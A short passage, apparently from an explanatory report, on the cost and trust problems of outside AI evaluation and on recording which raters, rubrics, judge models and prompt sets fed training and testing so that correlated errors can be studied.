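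Outside evaluation needs money and trust. In six months, METR raised commitments of about $71 million for all its work, including evaluations of particular companies. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide. Smaller projects, such as METR's three-week exercises, can still be worthwhile. Companies also risk leaks of valuable information. Reuters reports that they have discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at a rival at the same time. Such a ban would make it harder for an evaluator to notice that two companies had the same blind spot.

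The cheapest step is to record which raters, vendors, rubrics, judge models and prompt collections went into training and which went into each test. This record would show where to spend money on measuring how strongly the errors in training and testing are related, but it would not measure that itself.
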